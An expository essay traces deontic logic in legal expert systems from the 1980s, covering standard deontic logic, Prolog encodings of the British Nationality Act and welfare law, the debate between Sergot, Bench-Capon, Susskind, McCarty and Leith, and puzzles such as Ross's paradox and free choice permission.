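# Deontic logic in the computer representation of law since the 1980s

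## What deontic logic is, and what a program needs in order to represent a statute

Deontic logic (from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding") is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It studies what follows from what because of words like "must", "may" and "must not", as ordinary logic does for "and", "not" and "all". It developed within philosophy from the 1950s onwards. The advances since about 1990 came largely from contact with other fields, including computer science and legal theory, according to the preface to the second volume of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*.

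Since the early 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have written programs that represent statutes and apply their rules to the facts of a case, and have argued over whether such programs need deontic logic. The early programs mostly did without it, although statutes are full of "shall" and "may", which seem to call for it.

A library has two rules. A borrower must return a book within four weeks, and a borrower who doesn't must pay a £5 fine. Ada borrowed *Emma* five weeks ago and still has it. Does she owe money, and if so, why? May she keep the book for another week if she is willing to pay? Has she done anything wrong? A simple program can answer the question about money, but the other answers depend on what the program stores about the word "must".

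### Rules as a program stores them

*Is modal logic necessary or to be desired for expert systems* (Herrestad 1996) describes a knowledge-based system as having a database of assertions about some subject and an inference mechanism that draws conclusions from them. In the 1980s, people called those that dealt with law "legal expert systems". A knowledge-based system can list the premises and steps behind a conclusion, and Herrestad thinks this suits law particularly well because the justification there tends to matter more than the solution. For example, if Ada wants to contest her £5 fine, being told only that she owes it won't help her much.

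A common way to write the assertions is as Horn clauses, rules of the form "A if B1 and ... and Bn", with one conclusion and any number of conditions. A clause with no conditions is simply a fact. The programming language Prolog rests on clauses of this kind. Here is the library's fine, with capital letters standing for any borrower and any book:

```
1. borrowed(ada, emma).
2. four_weeks_passed(ada, emma).
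3. owes_fine(X, B) if borrowed(X, B) and four_weeks_passed(X, B)
                   and not returned_in_time(X, B).
```

To determine whether Ada owes a fine on *Emma*, the program works backwards from the conclusion. It matches the question with the start of line 3, substitutes Ada for X and *Emma* for B, and tries to prove the conditions one at a time. Lines 1 and 2 satisfy the conditions about borrowing and the four weeks. For the condition that begins with "not", the program tries to prove that Ada returned the book in time, finds no fact or rule that would prove it, and so treats the statement as false. This is called negation as failure. The program therefore answers yes, and the record of the matches serves as the explanation. Strictly speaking, a Horn clause has no negative conditions, so line 3 is a Horn clause with an extension that Prolog provides.

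Under negation as failure, a new fact can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. If a clerk adds the fact that Ada returned the book in time, the program no longer concludes that she owes a fine. This is useful for rules containing "unless", but it makes the program's answers only as accurate as its records. If Ada returned the book and nobody scanned it, she gets a fine. The program also answers "no" whenever it cannot prove that a fine is due, so with line 3 as the only rule about fines, its "if" works in practice like "if and only if".

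Nothing in the three lines means "must". The expression `owes_fine` is only a label, and the program would run the same way if the label were `xyz`. The duty to return the book appears only as a condition for the fine, so someone who read only the program could not tell a library that forbids late returns from one that sells extra weeks at £5. A programmer could add labels such as `must_return` and `may_keep`, but the program would then store both "Ada must return *Emma*" and "Ada may keep *Emma*" without reporting a conflict, unless it also had a rule that the two exclude each other. Deontic logic is, among other things, an attempt to state such rules once, for every duty and every permission.

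### Allen's drafting method and von Wright's logic

The idea of writing law in logical form is older than the programs. Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, proposed that lawyers draft statutes and contracts with six explicit connectives: "and", "not", "if ... then", "if and only if", and separate signs for the "or" that allows both and the "or" that does not. Layman Allen, then at Yale Law School, wanted to remove the ambiguities that drafters create by accident. His main example is section 65 of the American Uniform Sales Act, under which a seller may cancel a sale if the goods are undelivered, the buyer has backed out or defaulted, and the seller gives notice. The wording leaves unclear whether notice is one way to gain the right to cancel or the only way. The same doubt arises for each of the three conditions, so Allen counted 2³ = 8 readings. Negation as failure automatically resolves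 this doubt between "if" and "if and only if".

Allen also used the method to simplify the tax code, condensing a section on prizes and part of another section into a single rule. Allen then checked the new version against the old for all 32 combinations of the relevant facts. A programmer would test an encoded statute in a very similar way. But the notation represents only the connectives between statements, not the structure within them. In the analysis of section 65, the single letter F stands for the whole conclusion, "the seller may totally rescind the contract or the sale". As with `owes_fine`, rules of inference cannot use the "may" because it is not represented separately.

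The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published a logic of obligation and permission in 1951. It drew on an old idea, that duty and permission behave like necessity and possibility. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, trace this idea to fourteenth-century logicians and to Leibniz, who called the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited "modalities of law". Von Wright (1957), in *Deontic Logic*, a reprint of the 1951 paper, takes permission as the one undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, obligatory if not doing it is forbidden, and indifferent if doing it and not doing it are both permitted, as smoking is in a smoking compartment. Permission follows two principles. The first is that "A or B" is permitted exactly when at least one of A and B is permitted, and the second is that for any act, at least one of the act and its omission is permitted.

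Von Wright derived a mechanical test from these. A truth table determines whether any formula of the system is a logical truth, so a machine could in principle do the checking. But the tables grow quickly: by Hilpinen and McNamara's count, *m* basic acts require up to 2^(2^m) − 1 rows, which is 15 for two acts and more than four billion for five.

The grammar is a more serious limitation for law. Von Wright's operators attach to names of acts, such as "theft" or "smoking", and not to sentences. One can write that A is obligatory but cannot combine this with the statement that somebody did A. McNamara points out in *Deontic Logic*, a separate survey, that this leaves no way to express a violation, "A is obligatory and A is not done". The library's fine depends on that combination. Other logicians soon let the operators apply to whole sentences, and von Wright later did the same.

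### Standard deontic logic

Let *p* be any sentence, for instance "Ada returns *Emma* within four weeks". Then O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, P*p* that it is permitted and F*p* that it is forbidden. One operator suffices to define the others. With ¬ for "not":

- P*p* means ¬O¬*p*: a thing is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.
- F*p* means O¬*p*: a thing is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.

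It follows that O*p* is the same as ¬P¬*p* and as F¬*p*, and that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Lawyers can disagree about whether silence in a code amounts to permission, but under the definitions it always does. Hilpinen and McNamara list this among the objections to the standard systems, since an authority may never have ruled on *p*.

Standard deontic logic, SDL for short, is the system that most later work either uses or reacts against. It consists of the following:

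- all of propositional logic, including modus ponens (from *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*);
- the axiom K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*);
- the axiom D: O*p* → P*p*;
- the rule of necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, then O*p* is a theorem.

Axiom K says that if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. Suppose it is obligatory that Ada returns the book, and obligatory that if she returns it, she returns it to the front desk. Then it is obligatory that she returns it to the front desk. Axiom D, O*p* → P*p*, excludes conflicts because it is equivalent to saying that O*p* and O¬*p* are never both true. The rule of necessitation is odder, because it makes it obligatory that Ada either returns the book or does not. Von Wright rejected the rule because he held that neither ordinary language nor logic shows that a tautologous act must be obligatory. McNamara treats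 it as mostly a convenience that places SDL in a well-studied family, the normal modal logics, where SDL is called KD.

SDL serves as a common point of comparison in deontic logic, but Hilpinen and McNamara think it fair to say that most researchers reject at least one of its theses on some prominent reading of O.

The meaning of the formulas comes from possible worlds, complete ways things might be. A model has a set of worlds and a relation R between them, where R*uv* means that *v* is ideal by the standards in force at *u*: every obligation that holds at *u* is met at *v*. The truth conditions are then:

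- O*p* is true at *u* if *p* is true at every world *v* with R*uv*.
- P*p* is true at *u* if *p* is true at some world *v* with R*uv*.

The only restriction on R is that every world has at least one ideal world related to it, which makes axiom D valid. If *p* is true in all the ideal worlds and there is at least one of them, then *p* is true in some ideal world, so *p* is permitted. Without the restriction, a world could have no ideal worlds related to it, and in that world everything would be obligatory and nothing permitted.

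In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is true. A logic of duty has to reject the corresponding formula, O*p* → *p*, because it would mean that whatever is obligatory happens. Two worlds are enough for a counterexample. Suppose Ada keeps the book too long in world *u* and returns it on time in world *v*, and *v* is the only ideal world for both. Let *p* mean that Ada returns the book on time. Then O*p* is true at *u*, because *p* is true at *v*, but *p* is false at *u*. The formula would be valid only if every world were ideal by its own standards, and then nobody could ever break a rule. The logic of "ought" that the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926 has this flaw. As McNamara recounts, one can prove in it that what ought to be the case and what is the case are equivalent.

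The relation R only sorts worlds into ideal and not ideal. McNamara prefers to call the ideal ones "acceptable", and stresses that the semantics contains no further ranking. If Ada returns the book late, a world in which she pays the £5 and a world in which she refuses are both outside the ideal set, and the model ranks neither above the other.

One consequence of SDL is the source of many later arguments. If *p* entails *q*, then O*p* entails O*q*. The proof takes four lines:

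1. Assume that *p* → *q* is a theorem.
2. By necessitation, O(*p* → *q*) is a theorem.
3. Axiom K gives O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*).
4. Modus ponens on lines 2 and 3 gives O*p* → O*q*.

Line 1 requires *p* → *q* to be a theorem, and it is not enough for *p* → *q* to happen to be true. If *q* holds in every world where *p* holds, and *p* holds in all the ideal worlds, then *q* holds in all the ideal worlds too. Often this is the result we want, since a duty to pay the fine in cash brings with it a duty to pay the fine. But "Ada returns the book" also entails "Ada returns the book or burns it", so if Ada has a duty to return the book, SDL gives her a duty to return it or burn it. The medieval theologian Stephen Langton raised a doubt about the same principle as applied to willing, which Hilpinen and McNamara restate for "ought". Necessarily, if a man visits his sick father, the father is sick.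 The man ought to visit his sick father, but it hardly follows that the father ought to be sick.

### From conditional duties to duties

Many of a statute's duties are conditional, such as a borrower's duty to pay if a book is late. To advise a borrower such as Ada, a program has to derive an unconditional duty from the conditional one. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, call the two ways of doing this "detachment principles", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan.

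In factual detachment, an obligation follows from a conditional obligation and the fact that its condition holds. For example, if Ada must pay when the book is late, and the book is late, then she must pay. In deontic detachment, an obligation follows from a conditional obligation and an obligation to make its condition true. If Ada must use the front desk when she returns the book, and she must return the book, then she must return it to the front desk, regardless of what she actually does.

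The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* explains that SDL has two obvious ways to write "if *p*, then *q* is obligatory", each of which supports only one kind of detachment. The formula *p* → O*q* puts the "if" outside the obligation and supports factual detachment by modus ponens, while O(*p* → *q*) puts it inside and supports deontic detachment by axiom K. Many logicians therefore write conditional duties with a special two-place operator, O(*q*/*p*), read as "*q* is obligatory given *p*", and then have to decide which kind of detachment it should obey. Chisholm's paradox, a 1963 puzzle about broken duties, made that choice contested.

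The three-line library program does something like factual detachment when it checks the conditions and draws the conclusion. It has no counterpart to deontic detachment, because that would have to start from a duty to return the book, and the program contains no such duty.

From about 1982, the field was divided over whether this is a defect. In that year Marek Sergot, a logic programmer at Imperial College London, argued that legal expert systems could be built without deontic logic. His group's later program for the British Nationality Act, which works out who is a citizen, has no operator for obligation. Thorne McCarty and Richard Susskind, two other leading figures, held that deontic logic was desirable or even required. Herrestad looked for a legal expert system that used it and found none, even though he looked at Susskind's own. This was partly because there were no automatic theorem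 provers at the time for modal logics, the family to which SDL belongs.

Herrestad also separates two questions that participants in the dispute tend to treat as one: whether a program that represents law must handle obligations as obligations, and, if it must, whether it needs a deontic logic to do so. Just as wings are only one way to fly, SDL may be only one way for a program to distinguish what Ada did from what she ought to have done, even if the program has to make that distinction.

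## The view that statutes can be programmed as definitions

Under section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act comes into force "shall be a British citizen" if the mother or father is, at the time, a British citizen or settled in the country. This "shall" imposes no duty that anyone could break, because a baby who meets the conditions is automatically a citizen. There is therefore no case here in which *p* is obligatory (O*p*) but false, and a plain "if" seems to be enough to represent the rule.

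*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a substantial part of statute law as "basically definitional". Its program is the best-known evidence for the view that a computer can apply legislation without any logic of obligation.

### From LEGOL to the British Nationality Act

The work grew out of LEGOL, a computer language that Ronald Stamper's project was developing in the 1970s for legislation and for organisations that run on regulations. A LEGOL programmer first analysed the things, concepts and relationships in a piece of law and then wrote rules to manipulate them. The rules operated on tables of data and had special operators for time. The programmer combined the rules using ordinary program controls such as loops.

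In 1980 Marek Sergot showed how to read LEGOL's rules and controls as statements of logic. This version left out the analysis of concepts, which was Stamper's main interest, but it both described the law and simulated its effects. It could also work backwards from a conclusion, which let it handle definitions that refer to themselves, such as a definition of citizenship in which a child's status depends on a parent's.

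Chris Moss suggested the British Nationality Act as a test. The Act was controversial when the government proposed it because it created several new classes of citizenship, and the group hoped that writing out the definitions would clarify the dispute. It was also convenient because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, free of case law. Sergot and colleagues admit that they chose the Act because it suited their limited aim, so their success doesn't show that other statutes would be as easy.

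### Section 1(1), step by step

Here is a first attempt at the part of section 1(1) about citizen parents, in the notation of the library program. X is the child, Z a parent and D the date of birth:

```
citizen(X) if born_in_uk(X) and birth_date(X, D)
           and act_in_force(D)
           and parent(Z, X) and citizen_on(Z, D).
```

Two more clauses define a parent as a mother or a father. The part about settled parents would repeat all the conditions except the last, so the programmers introduced an intermediate concept, a parent who qualifies:

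```
qualifying_parent(X, D) if parent(Z, X) and citizen_on(Z, D).
qualifying_parent(X, D) if parent(Z, X) and settled_on(Z, D).

citizen(X) if born_in_uk(X) and birth_date(X, D)
           and act_in_force(D) and qualifying_parent(X, D).
```

Two clauses with the same conclusion do the work of "or", because Prolog tries each in turn.

Later parts of the Act required revisions to the program. Section 1(3) gives some children a right to register as citizens if they are not already citizens "by virtue of" section 1(1) or 1(2), so the program had to record the section under which a person becomes a citizen. It also had to track dates. The conclusion therefore became "X acquires British citizenship on date D by section 1.1". A separate rule makes someone a citizen on a given date if that person is alive, acquired citizenship on or before that date and has not lost it in between.

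Section 48 allows a parent who died before the birth to count in certain circumstances, and this needed only a few extra clauses in the program. But the Act also treats a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. A man can therefore become someone's father, for the purposes of the Act, years after the birth. The programmers had to attach a date to parenthood and change every rule that mentioned a parent.

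The program ran inside APES, a system built on Prolog that prompts the user for missing facts and explains its conclusions. In one consultation, a user asks whether Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983, is a citizen on 16 January 1984. When the program prompts for the name of Peter's father, the user types "why" and gets the chain of rules that makes the father relevant. After questions about the father's status and whether Peter has renounced or lost citizenship, the program concludes that Peter is a citizen by section 1.1. The user can then type "how" to see the rules and facts behind the answer. The group's simplest method for vague conditions was to assume that they hold and qualify the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

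### Abandoned infants and people who would have been citizens

Section 1(2) treats newborn infants found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". This rule has the form "conclude *p* if you fail to show not-*p*", the reverse of negation as failure.

Using negation as failure for both halves produces the wrong result. If nobody knows who an infant's parents are, the program cannot prove that the infant has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the infant has none. It then treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship, which the Act is meant to grant in this case.

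The programmers avoided this by giving "the contrary" its own definition. Under it, an infant was not born to a qualifying parent if both parents are known and neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the contrary cannot be proved and the infant becomes a citizen. Defining when a known parent fails to qualify would have required negating every route to citizenship in the Act. The programmers judged that impractical and made the program ask the user. They also noticed that the program would have to withdraw the infant's citizenship if the parents turned up later and neither qualified. The drafters do not seem to have thought of this, since the Act has no provision for it.

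Another clause covers someone who would have become a citizen by descent "but for his having died". Logicians find such counterfactual conditions notoriously difficult, because it is unclear what else would have been different if the person had lived. Sergot and colleagues thought the drafters had used the phrase only to avoid writing out a long list of conditions. So the programmers wrote out the list, with one set of rules for people alive when the Act came into force and another for people who had died before then but otherwise met the conditions. They found the work extremely tedious, and it added considerably to the number of rules.

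These difficulties support the group's position on deontic logic, at least for this Act. Negation and counterfactuals caused most of the logical problems, and an operator for obligation would not have helped with either.

### A permission becomes two rules

The Act does contain permissions. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to treat a twelve-month limit as one of six years. Sergot and colleagues acknowledge that from the minister's point of view this is a permission to use discretion. For the purpose of working out who is a citizen, they replaced it with two ordinary rules. Leaving out the other conditions, these amount to:

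```
may_register(X) if applied_within(X, 12_months).
may_register(X) if applied_within(X, 6_years)
                and minister_allows_extension(X).
```

The second rule works for an applicant who wants to know the outcome, because the outcome depends only on the minister's actual decision. But the two rules can't be used to determine whether the minister was entitled to extend the limit, because an extension granted without special circumstances would also satisfy the condition.

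Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal assistance. Memory was a problem on the small computers of the time. By December, a fairly self-contained part of about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a machine with 128 kilobytes. The group estimated that the complete Act, at about 500 rules, would need 512 kilobytes.

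The parts Sadri left out were mostly amendments to other Acts, repeals, offences and related proceedings, and decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion. The offence provisions are where a nationality statute deals with people who break its prohibitions, so the program could do without a representation of wrongdoing partly because the group chose not to translate them.

*The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a 2022 assessment by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, classes the program as a proof of concept; the group did not set out to build a finished product. The assessment adds that the program treats the Act in isolation from other law, and that a user's answer about a vague term may differ from a court's.

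### A larger and messier statute

In April 1986 the Imperial College group turned to Supplementary Benefit, then the safety net of the UK's welfare system, to meet the objection that the British Nationality Act was unusually tidy. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* (Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, 1987) describes about 600 pages of law, made up of an Act and ten sets of regulations. Clerks with no legal training applied it using an official handbook of similar size.

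Two people who had never done such work before wrote the first version in about two months. It had some 450 clauses and covered, by the group's estimate, about 90% of the relevant law, meaning the roughly 120 pages that determine whether a person is entitled to the benefit. The group left out provisions such as the Secretary of State's duty to provide "resettlement units", which offer temporary board and lodging to people without a settled way of life. A minister can fail in that duty, so the provision is not a definition in the way that section 1(1) is, but it does not affect whether a particular claimant gets the benefit.

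As before, the hard problems came from other features of the regulations, which have their own rules for what counts as a continuous period and constantly refer to one another. For example, under one paragraph a claimant who works at least 35 hours a week is in full-time work, with an exception for certain self-employed people who are working "within the meaning of" that same paragraph. A direct translation is circular and makes Prolog loop. If the programmer removes the circularity by substitution, nobody can ever fall under the exception. Bench-Capon and colleagues concluded that the phrase must refer here to the paragraph without its exception, although elsewhere it seems to refer to the whole paragraph, so they needed two predicates for it.

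The rules on savings have another kind of gap. An instalment of a lump sum counts as capital or as income depending on how the claimant's total capital compares with £3,000, so when there are two instalments, the treatment of each can depend on the treatment of the other. If someone has £2,000 of undisputed capital and instalments of £500 and £600, more than one total is consistent with the regulation. The clerks' handbook doesn't cover this case, which apparently doesn't arise in practice. For a similar difficulty elsewhere, its instruction is to choose the assessment most favourable to the claimant.

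### Keeping the program close to the text

Because the Supplementary Benefit rules changed often, the group also had to think about maintenance. *Hierarchical formalizations* (Routen and Bench-Capon 1991) gives an example from pensions law. Anyone over pensionable age on 5 July 1948 could qualify for a certain pension, and a separate section set pensionable age at 65 for men and 60 for women. In August 1978 an expert might have summed this up as "men over 95 and women over 90". A program built on that summary would have been wrong within a year. A program that used fixed dates of birth would stay correct for longer, but if Parliament changed the section on pensionable age, the programmer would have no indication that the pension rule needed changing too.

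Bench-Capon and others proposed isomorphism as the remedy, meaning that each part of the program matches an identifiable part of the statute. In *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) adopt most of a definition by the researcher Karpf. Under this definition, the programmer represents each legal source separately, preserves its structure and cross-references, and keeps the law separate from the handling of queries and facts. Bench-Capon and Coenen do not insist on Karpf's further requirement that the system follow the order of any procedural rules. One provision may become several rules in the program, but a single rule must never combine several provisions.

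An expert can then check the program against the statute piece by piece, and a team can divide the work according to the structure of the text. Bench-Capon and Coenen report that three developers, two of them new to legal systems, built a pilot in six person-months. They add that a single case proves nothing and that the claimed advantages need extensive testing.

By this standard, the two-rule treatment of section 3(4) is poor, because the six-year rule combines the subsection that sets the time limit with the subsection that lets the minister extend it. Routen and Bench-Capon would allow a program to contain statements about other statements, such as "this subsection has effect subject to these exceptions", though the program would then no longer be a simple logic program. A programmer could represent the minister's power as a statement about the time limit. The program would then be closer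 to the text, but the programmer would still have to decide how to handle the word "may".

### Two systems in use

By the late 1980s, supporters of the definitional approach could also point to systems that people used at work. *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* (Bench-Capon, 1989) discusses two, both built with commercial tools that offered only propositional logic.

The UK Department of Social Security used the Retirement Pension Forecast and Advice System to tell people by letter whether they could expect a state pension and how much. The calculation depended on work history, contributions, marriage, children and time abroad. Clerks who did it by hand were slow and made mistakes, often by overlooking rules that seldom applied. Under some conditions a married woman could use her husband's contribution record in place of her own, an option that a forecast can treat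 as one more calculation.

The system handled over 300,000 cases a year and recovered its development cost in less than a year. Bench-Capon puts the saving at around 1.7 million a year, presumably in pounds, since the department was British. Staff dealt separately with applicants who had worked abroad. The system needed no judgement, and Bench-Capon says the department could have written it in a conventional programming language.

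Richard Susskind and Philip Capper's Latent Damage system guides lawyers through the law on negligence claims for damage that comes to light late. It is useful without deontic logic, although Susskind had argued in 1987 that the need for such logic in a legal computer system was "beyond dispute". He estimated that a competent lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the relevant Act, but could solve a problem with the system in five to ten minutes. He was assessing his own system, however, and comparing the time needed to learn a statute with the time needed to answer one question under it. Still, Capper, who had co-written the first book on the Act, was sometimes surprised by the system's answers and decided on reflection that they were right.

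### Bench-Capon's argument from routine cases

Bench-Capon wanted to explain how such systems could succeed while ignoring the advice of researchers like Susskind and McCarty. The argument starts from the fact that we use "must" for many kinds of necessity, and runs as follows:

1. Something is necessary only relative to a set of laws. An unsupported stone must fall, given the laws of nature, and parents must register a birth, given the law of the land.
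2. The kind of necessity matters only when we think of stepping outside those laws. Legal and moral "musts" seem special because we can so easily imagine someone breaking them.
3. As long as we stay within a given set of laws, we can treat what they make necessary as simply necessary.
4. An official who decides routine claims has no power to change the law or to go against it. One who ignores it is no longer doing the job.
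5. A program that supports such an official can therefore reason as though whatever the law requires is the case.

This view is persuasive for pensions. If the rules entitle someone to a certain weekly amount, the clerk does not need to distinguish the amount that ought to be due from the amount that is due.

But premise 4 is about whether the official obeys the law, and many laws are addressed to other people. The librarian who deals with Ada also has no power to change the rules. Yet if the librarian's program treated it as necessary that borrowers return books within four weeks, the program would conclude that Ada had returned *Emma*, and nobody would ever owe a fine. The librarian can, however, treat it as necessary that Ada owes £5. So the argument works for rules that attach a result to the facts. For a duty that members of the public can break, it works only if the programmer turns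 the duty into a condition for some result, as the library program does.

Officials can also make mistakes. Bench-Capon and colleagues had themselves proposed a system that would check a clerk's assessment against the legislation, treated as a set of constraints, and point out disagreements. Such a system has to distinguish what the clerk decided from what the clerk should have decided. The proposed system does this by comparing two sets of conclusions, without deontic operators.

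Bench-Capon accepts that the argument does not cover hard cases and gives an example from social security law. A person who claims a benefit late gets nothing for the period of the delay unless there was "good cause" for it. Case law establishes that being confined to the house by illness is good cause, unless the claimant lives with someone who could reasonably be expected to post the claim. If the cases show that a twelve-year-old could be expected to post it and a three-year-old could not, it is still unclear whether a claimant who lives with a six-year-old has good cause.

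A program that encodes the statute can derive what follows once the official has decided whether there was good cause, but it can't help with the decision. Bench-Capon says that for this it would need a model of how children develop, and perhaps the distance to the post box, none of which is in the legislation. An official who decides such a case may be making new law, and has to reason about what the rule ought to be. The same is true of a senior judge faced with two conflicting legal principles, who cannot treat both as necessary without contradicting himself. In Bench-Capon's view, deontic reasoning becomes critical at this point.

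The example is better evidence for the limits of encoded statutes than for deontic logic. The axioms K and D do not help decide whether a six-year-old can be trusted with a letter. Standard deontic logic would not help the judge much either, since axiom D excludes conflicting duties. Bench-Capon does explain why the two camps failed to address each other's arguments. Researchers who wanted to understand legal reasoning studied the landmark cases, while those who wanted to build useful systems studied the clerks, who make far more decisions.

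### Leith's objection

Philip Leith thought the enterprise was misconceived. He had begun a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981 and soon lost faith in them. An examiner who favoured Prolog asked him to cover logic programming more fully, and the added material became Leith (1986), *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. The dispute reached *The Guardian*, where Robert Kowalski, head of the Imperial College group, also wrote about it.

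Leith's central complaint in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010) is that these systems presuppose a settled core of legal meaning that a programmer can extract and write down. Leith holds that no such core exists. Law is "agonistic": a legal position takes shape against an opposing one, and lawyers constantly reinterpret the rules as they fit them to the facts of a dispute. Barristers interviewed by Leith and John Morison valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules, and one said that the success of almost every case depends on the judge. Leith asks the reader to imagine two litigants in court, each waving a printout that says they should win.

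Sergot and colleagues had already disclaimed part of this in 1986, when they wrote that they had not addressed "the broad and much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning", and had only implemented rules in order to apply them mechanically to individual cases. Routen and Bench-Capon likewise knew of nobody who believed that deduction from an encoded statute was the whole of legal reasoning. But Leith can cite bolder statements, such as Sergot's claim in 1982 that once the law is in a suitable logical form, "that formulation can function as a program which interprets the law". The objection has some force against how researchers promoted logic programming in the early 1980s, but less against what they later said about the nationality program.

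Each side also drew on different cases. Barristers see the disputes that people thought worth fighting over, while a pension clerk sees hundreds of files that nobody contests. Kowalski and Sergot made a related distinction in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They thought a system with one fixed interpretation could assist with routine administration, but that advising citizens or testing proposed legislation required systems that hold several, possibly conflicting, interpretations. This was a large concession to Leith, because advice to citizens had been one of the attractions of legal expert systems.

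Leith also doubts the reported successes, arguing that anyone who examines a supposedly working legal expert system will find that people don't use it and that it differs little from a list of boxes to tick. Leith's examples include a sentencing system for magistrates that never got beyond demonstrations. Leith does not discuss the pension system, whose caseload is hard to reconcile with such a general claim. However, Bench-Capon's remark that a conventional program could have done the pension system's job is close to Leith's comparison with a list of boxes.

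None of this is an argument for deontic logic, because a programmer who writes O*p* in place of *p* must still choose one reading of the statute first, and the opposing barrister can still dispute that reading.

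## The view that law needs a logic of permitted and required actions

Richard Susskind argued that programs that reason with legal rules need deontic logic because of how statutes are worded. In a 1987 passage that Bench-Capon quotes, he pointed out that legal rules typically contain words such as "must, ought, may, should, shall". He could not see how a program would draw conclusions from sentences containing these words without applying some logic of normative concepts, just as it applies propositional logic to "and" and "not".

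The argument is incomplete, because "shall" does not always impose a duty, as in "shall be a British citizen". Susskind's own account also needs little deontic logic. Later in the same book, he follows the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen in treating the legal "ought" as the link between a rule's conditions and its legal effects, and an ordinary "if" can represent that link.

Thorne McCarty, a professor of computer science and law at Rutgers University, also concluded that legal programs needed deontic logic, but his reasons came from trying to represent shares and bonds in a computer program.

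### Shares and bonds in TAXMAN

In the 1970s McCarty built TAXMAN, a program that applied US tax law to corporate reorganisations. According to Bench-Capon, McCarty formed his views on deontic logic when he ran into the limits of TAXMAN's early versions.

A program can easily record that someone owns 100 shares in a company, and it can apply tax rules in which `share` is only a label. But some tax cases depend on what a share is. A company that issues a bond must pay the holder interest on fixed dates and must repay the loan at the end. A company with ordinary shareholders may pay them a dividend, but usually doesn't have to. The difference between a bond and a share is hard to explain without "must" and "may", because in both cases an investor hands over money and hopes to get more back.

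Suppose a company issues "preferred shares" on which it must make a fixed payment every year, and which it must buy back after ten years. Despite the name, these duties are those of a bond. The classification matters because a US company can generally deduct interest from its taxable income, but not dividends. A program that has only the labels `share` and `bond` must ask the user which one applies. A program that describes each kind of security by its permissions and obligations can at least show how the new security resembles each kind.

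McCarty called such a description a "conceptual model" and thought building one was the most critical task in developing an intelligent legal information system. He expected the model to need logics of time and knowledge as well as a logic of obligation.

This argument is better than the one from vocabulary because it applies even to definitional rules. A rule that says what counts as a bond is definitional, but the definition contains duties. Supporters of plain logic programming can reply that a programmer could record the terms of each security with labels such as `must_pay_interest`. Those labels would be enough to list similarities, but they would not exclude each other on their own, just as `must_return` and `may_keep` do not in the library program. McCarty wanted general rules about what excludes what, and standard deontic logic (SDL) was the obvious place to look for them. But SDL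 gives strange results for "or", one of the most common words in contracts.

### Ross's paradox and free choice

The Danish jurist Alf Ross published the best-known example, now called Ross's paradox, in 1941. In SDL, if you ought to post a letter, it follows that you ought to post it or burn it. Since *p* entails "*p* or *q*", O*p* entails O(*p* or *q*), just as Ada's duty to return *Emma* gave her a duty to return it or burn it.

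Many logicians think it is harmless to infer a duty to return or burn a book from a duty to return it. If Ada burns the book, she satisfies the inferred duty but still breaks the original one, so the inferred duty gives her no excuse. The inference from "it is raining" to "it is raining or snowing" is also valid and sounds just as odd. A program could avoid printing such conclusions. However, this defence fails if people take the "or" as offering a choice, as they normally do with permissions.

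Suppose a notice at the library's front desk reads "Borrowers may pay fines by cash or cheque". Ada concludes that she may pay by cash and that she may pay by cheque. If *c* means that she pays by cash and *k* that she pays by cheque, she infers both P*c* and P*k* from P(*c* or *k*). Philosophers call this kind of permission "free choice permission".

SDL does not support the inference. P(*c* or *k*) is true if "*c* or *k*" is true in at least one ideal world. If there is only one ideal world, and in it Ada pays by cash and not by cheque, then P(*c* or *k*) is true and P*k* is false. A program based on SDL could therefore store the notice correctly and still be unable to infer that Ada may write a cheque.

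Adding the missing inference as an axiom is worse, because SDL already allows one to infer P(*p* or *q*) from P*p*. The proof resembles that of Ross's paradox. If "*p* or *q*" were forbidden, then *p* would be forbidden too, so if *p* is not forbidden, neither is "*p* or *q*". With the new axiom, P*p* then leads to P(*p* or *q*), and P(*p* or *q*) leads to P*q*. Permission to pay by cash becomes permission to do anything at all. Duties disappear as well:

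1. O*p* → P*p*, by axiom D.
2. P*p* → P(*p* or ¬*p*), by the inference just described.
3. P(*p* or ¬*p*) → P¬*p*, by the new axiom.
4. P¬*p* means the same as ¬O*p*.

So if *p* is obligatory, it is not obligatory, which means nothing can be obligatory. But the rule of necessitation makes every theorem obligatory, so the enlarged system is inconsistent.

One could instead deny that free choice is part of the meaning of "may", since it sometimes fails. If a librarian tells Ada, "You may pay by cash or cheque, but I forget which", Ada can't conclude that she may pay by cheque. On this view, listeners infer that they have a choice because the speaker didn't say anything more specific. Fusco (2015), in *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice*, proposes a single semantic solution to both puzzles. It combines a new meaning for "or" with an account of "may" and "ought" on which what someone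 ought to do can depend on what they actually do.

Designers of legal software need the inference whichever explanation is right, because a borrower whose cheque the library refuses can point to the notice. *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* (van der Meyden, 1990) argues that legal information systems need at least two notions of permission. One is the absence of a prohibition, and the other is free choice permission, which the paper argues standard modal logics cannot adequately represent.

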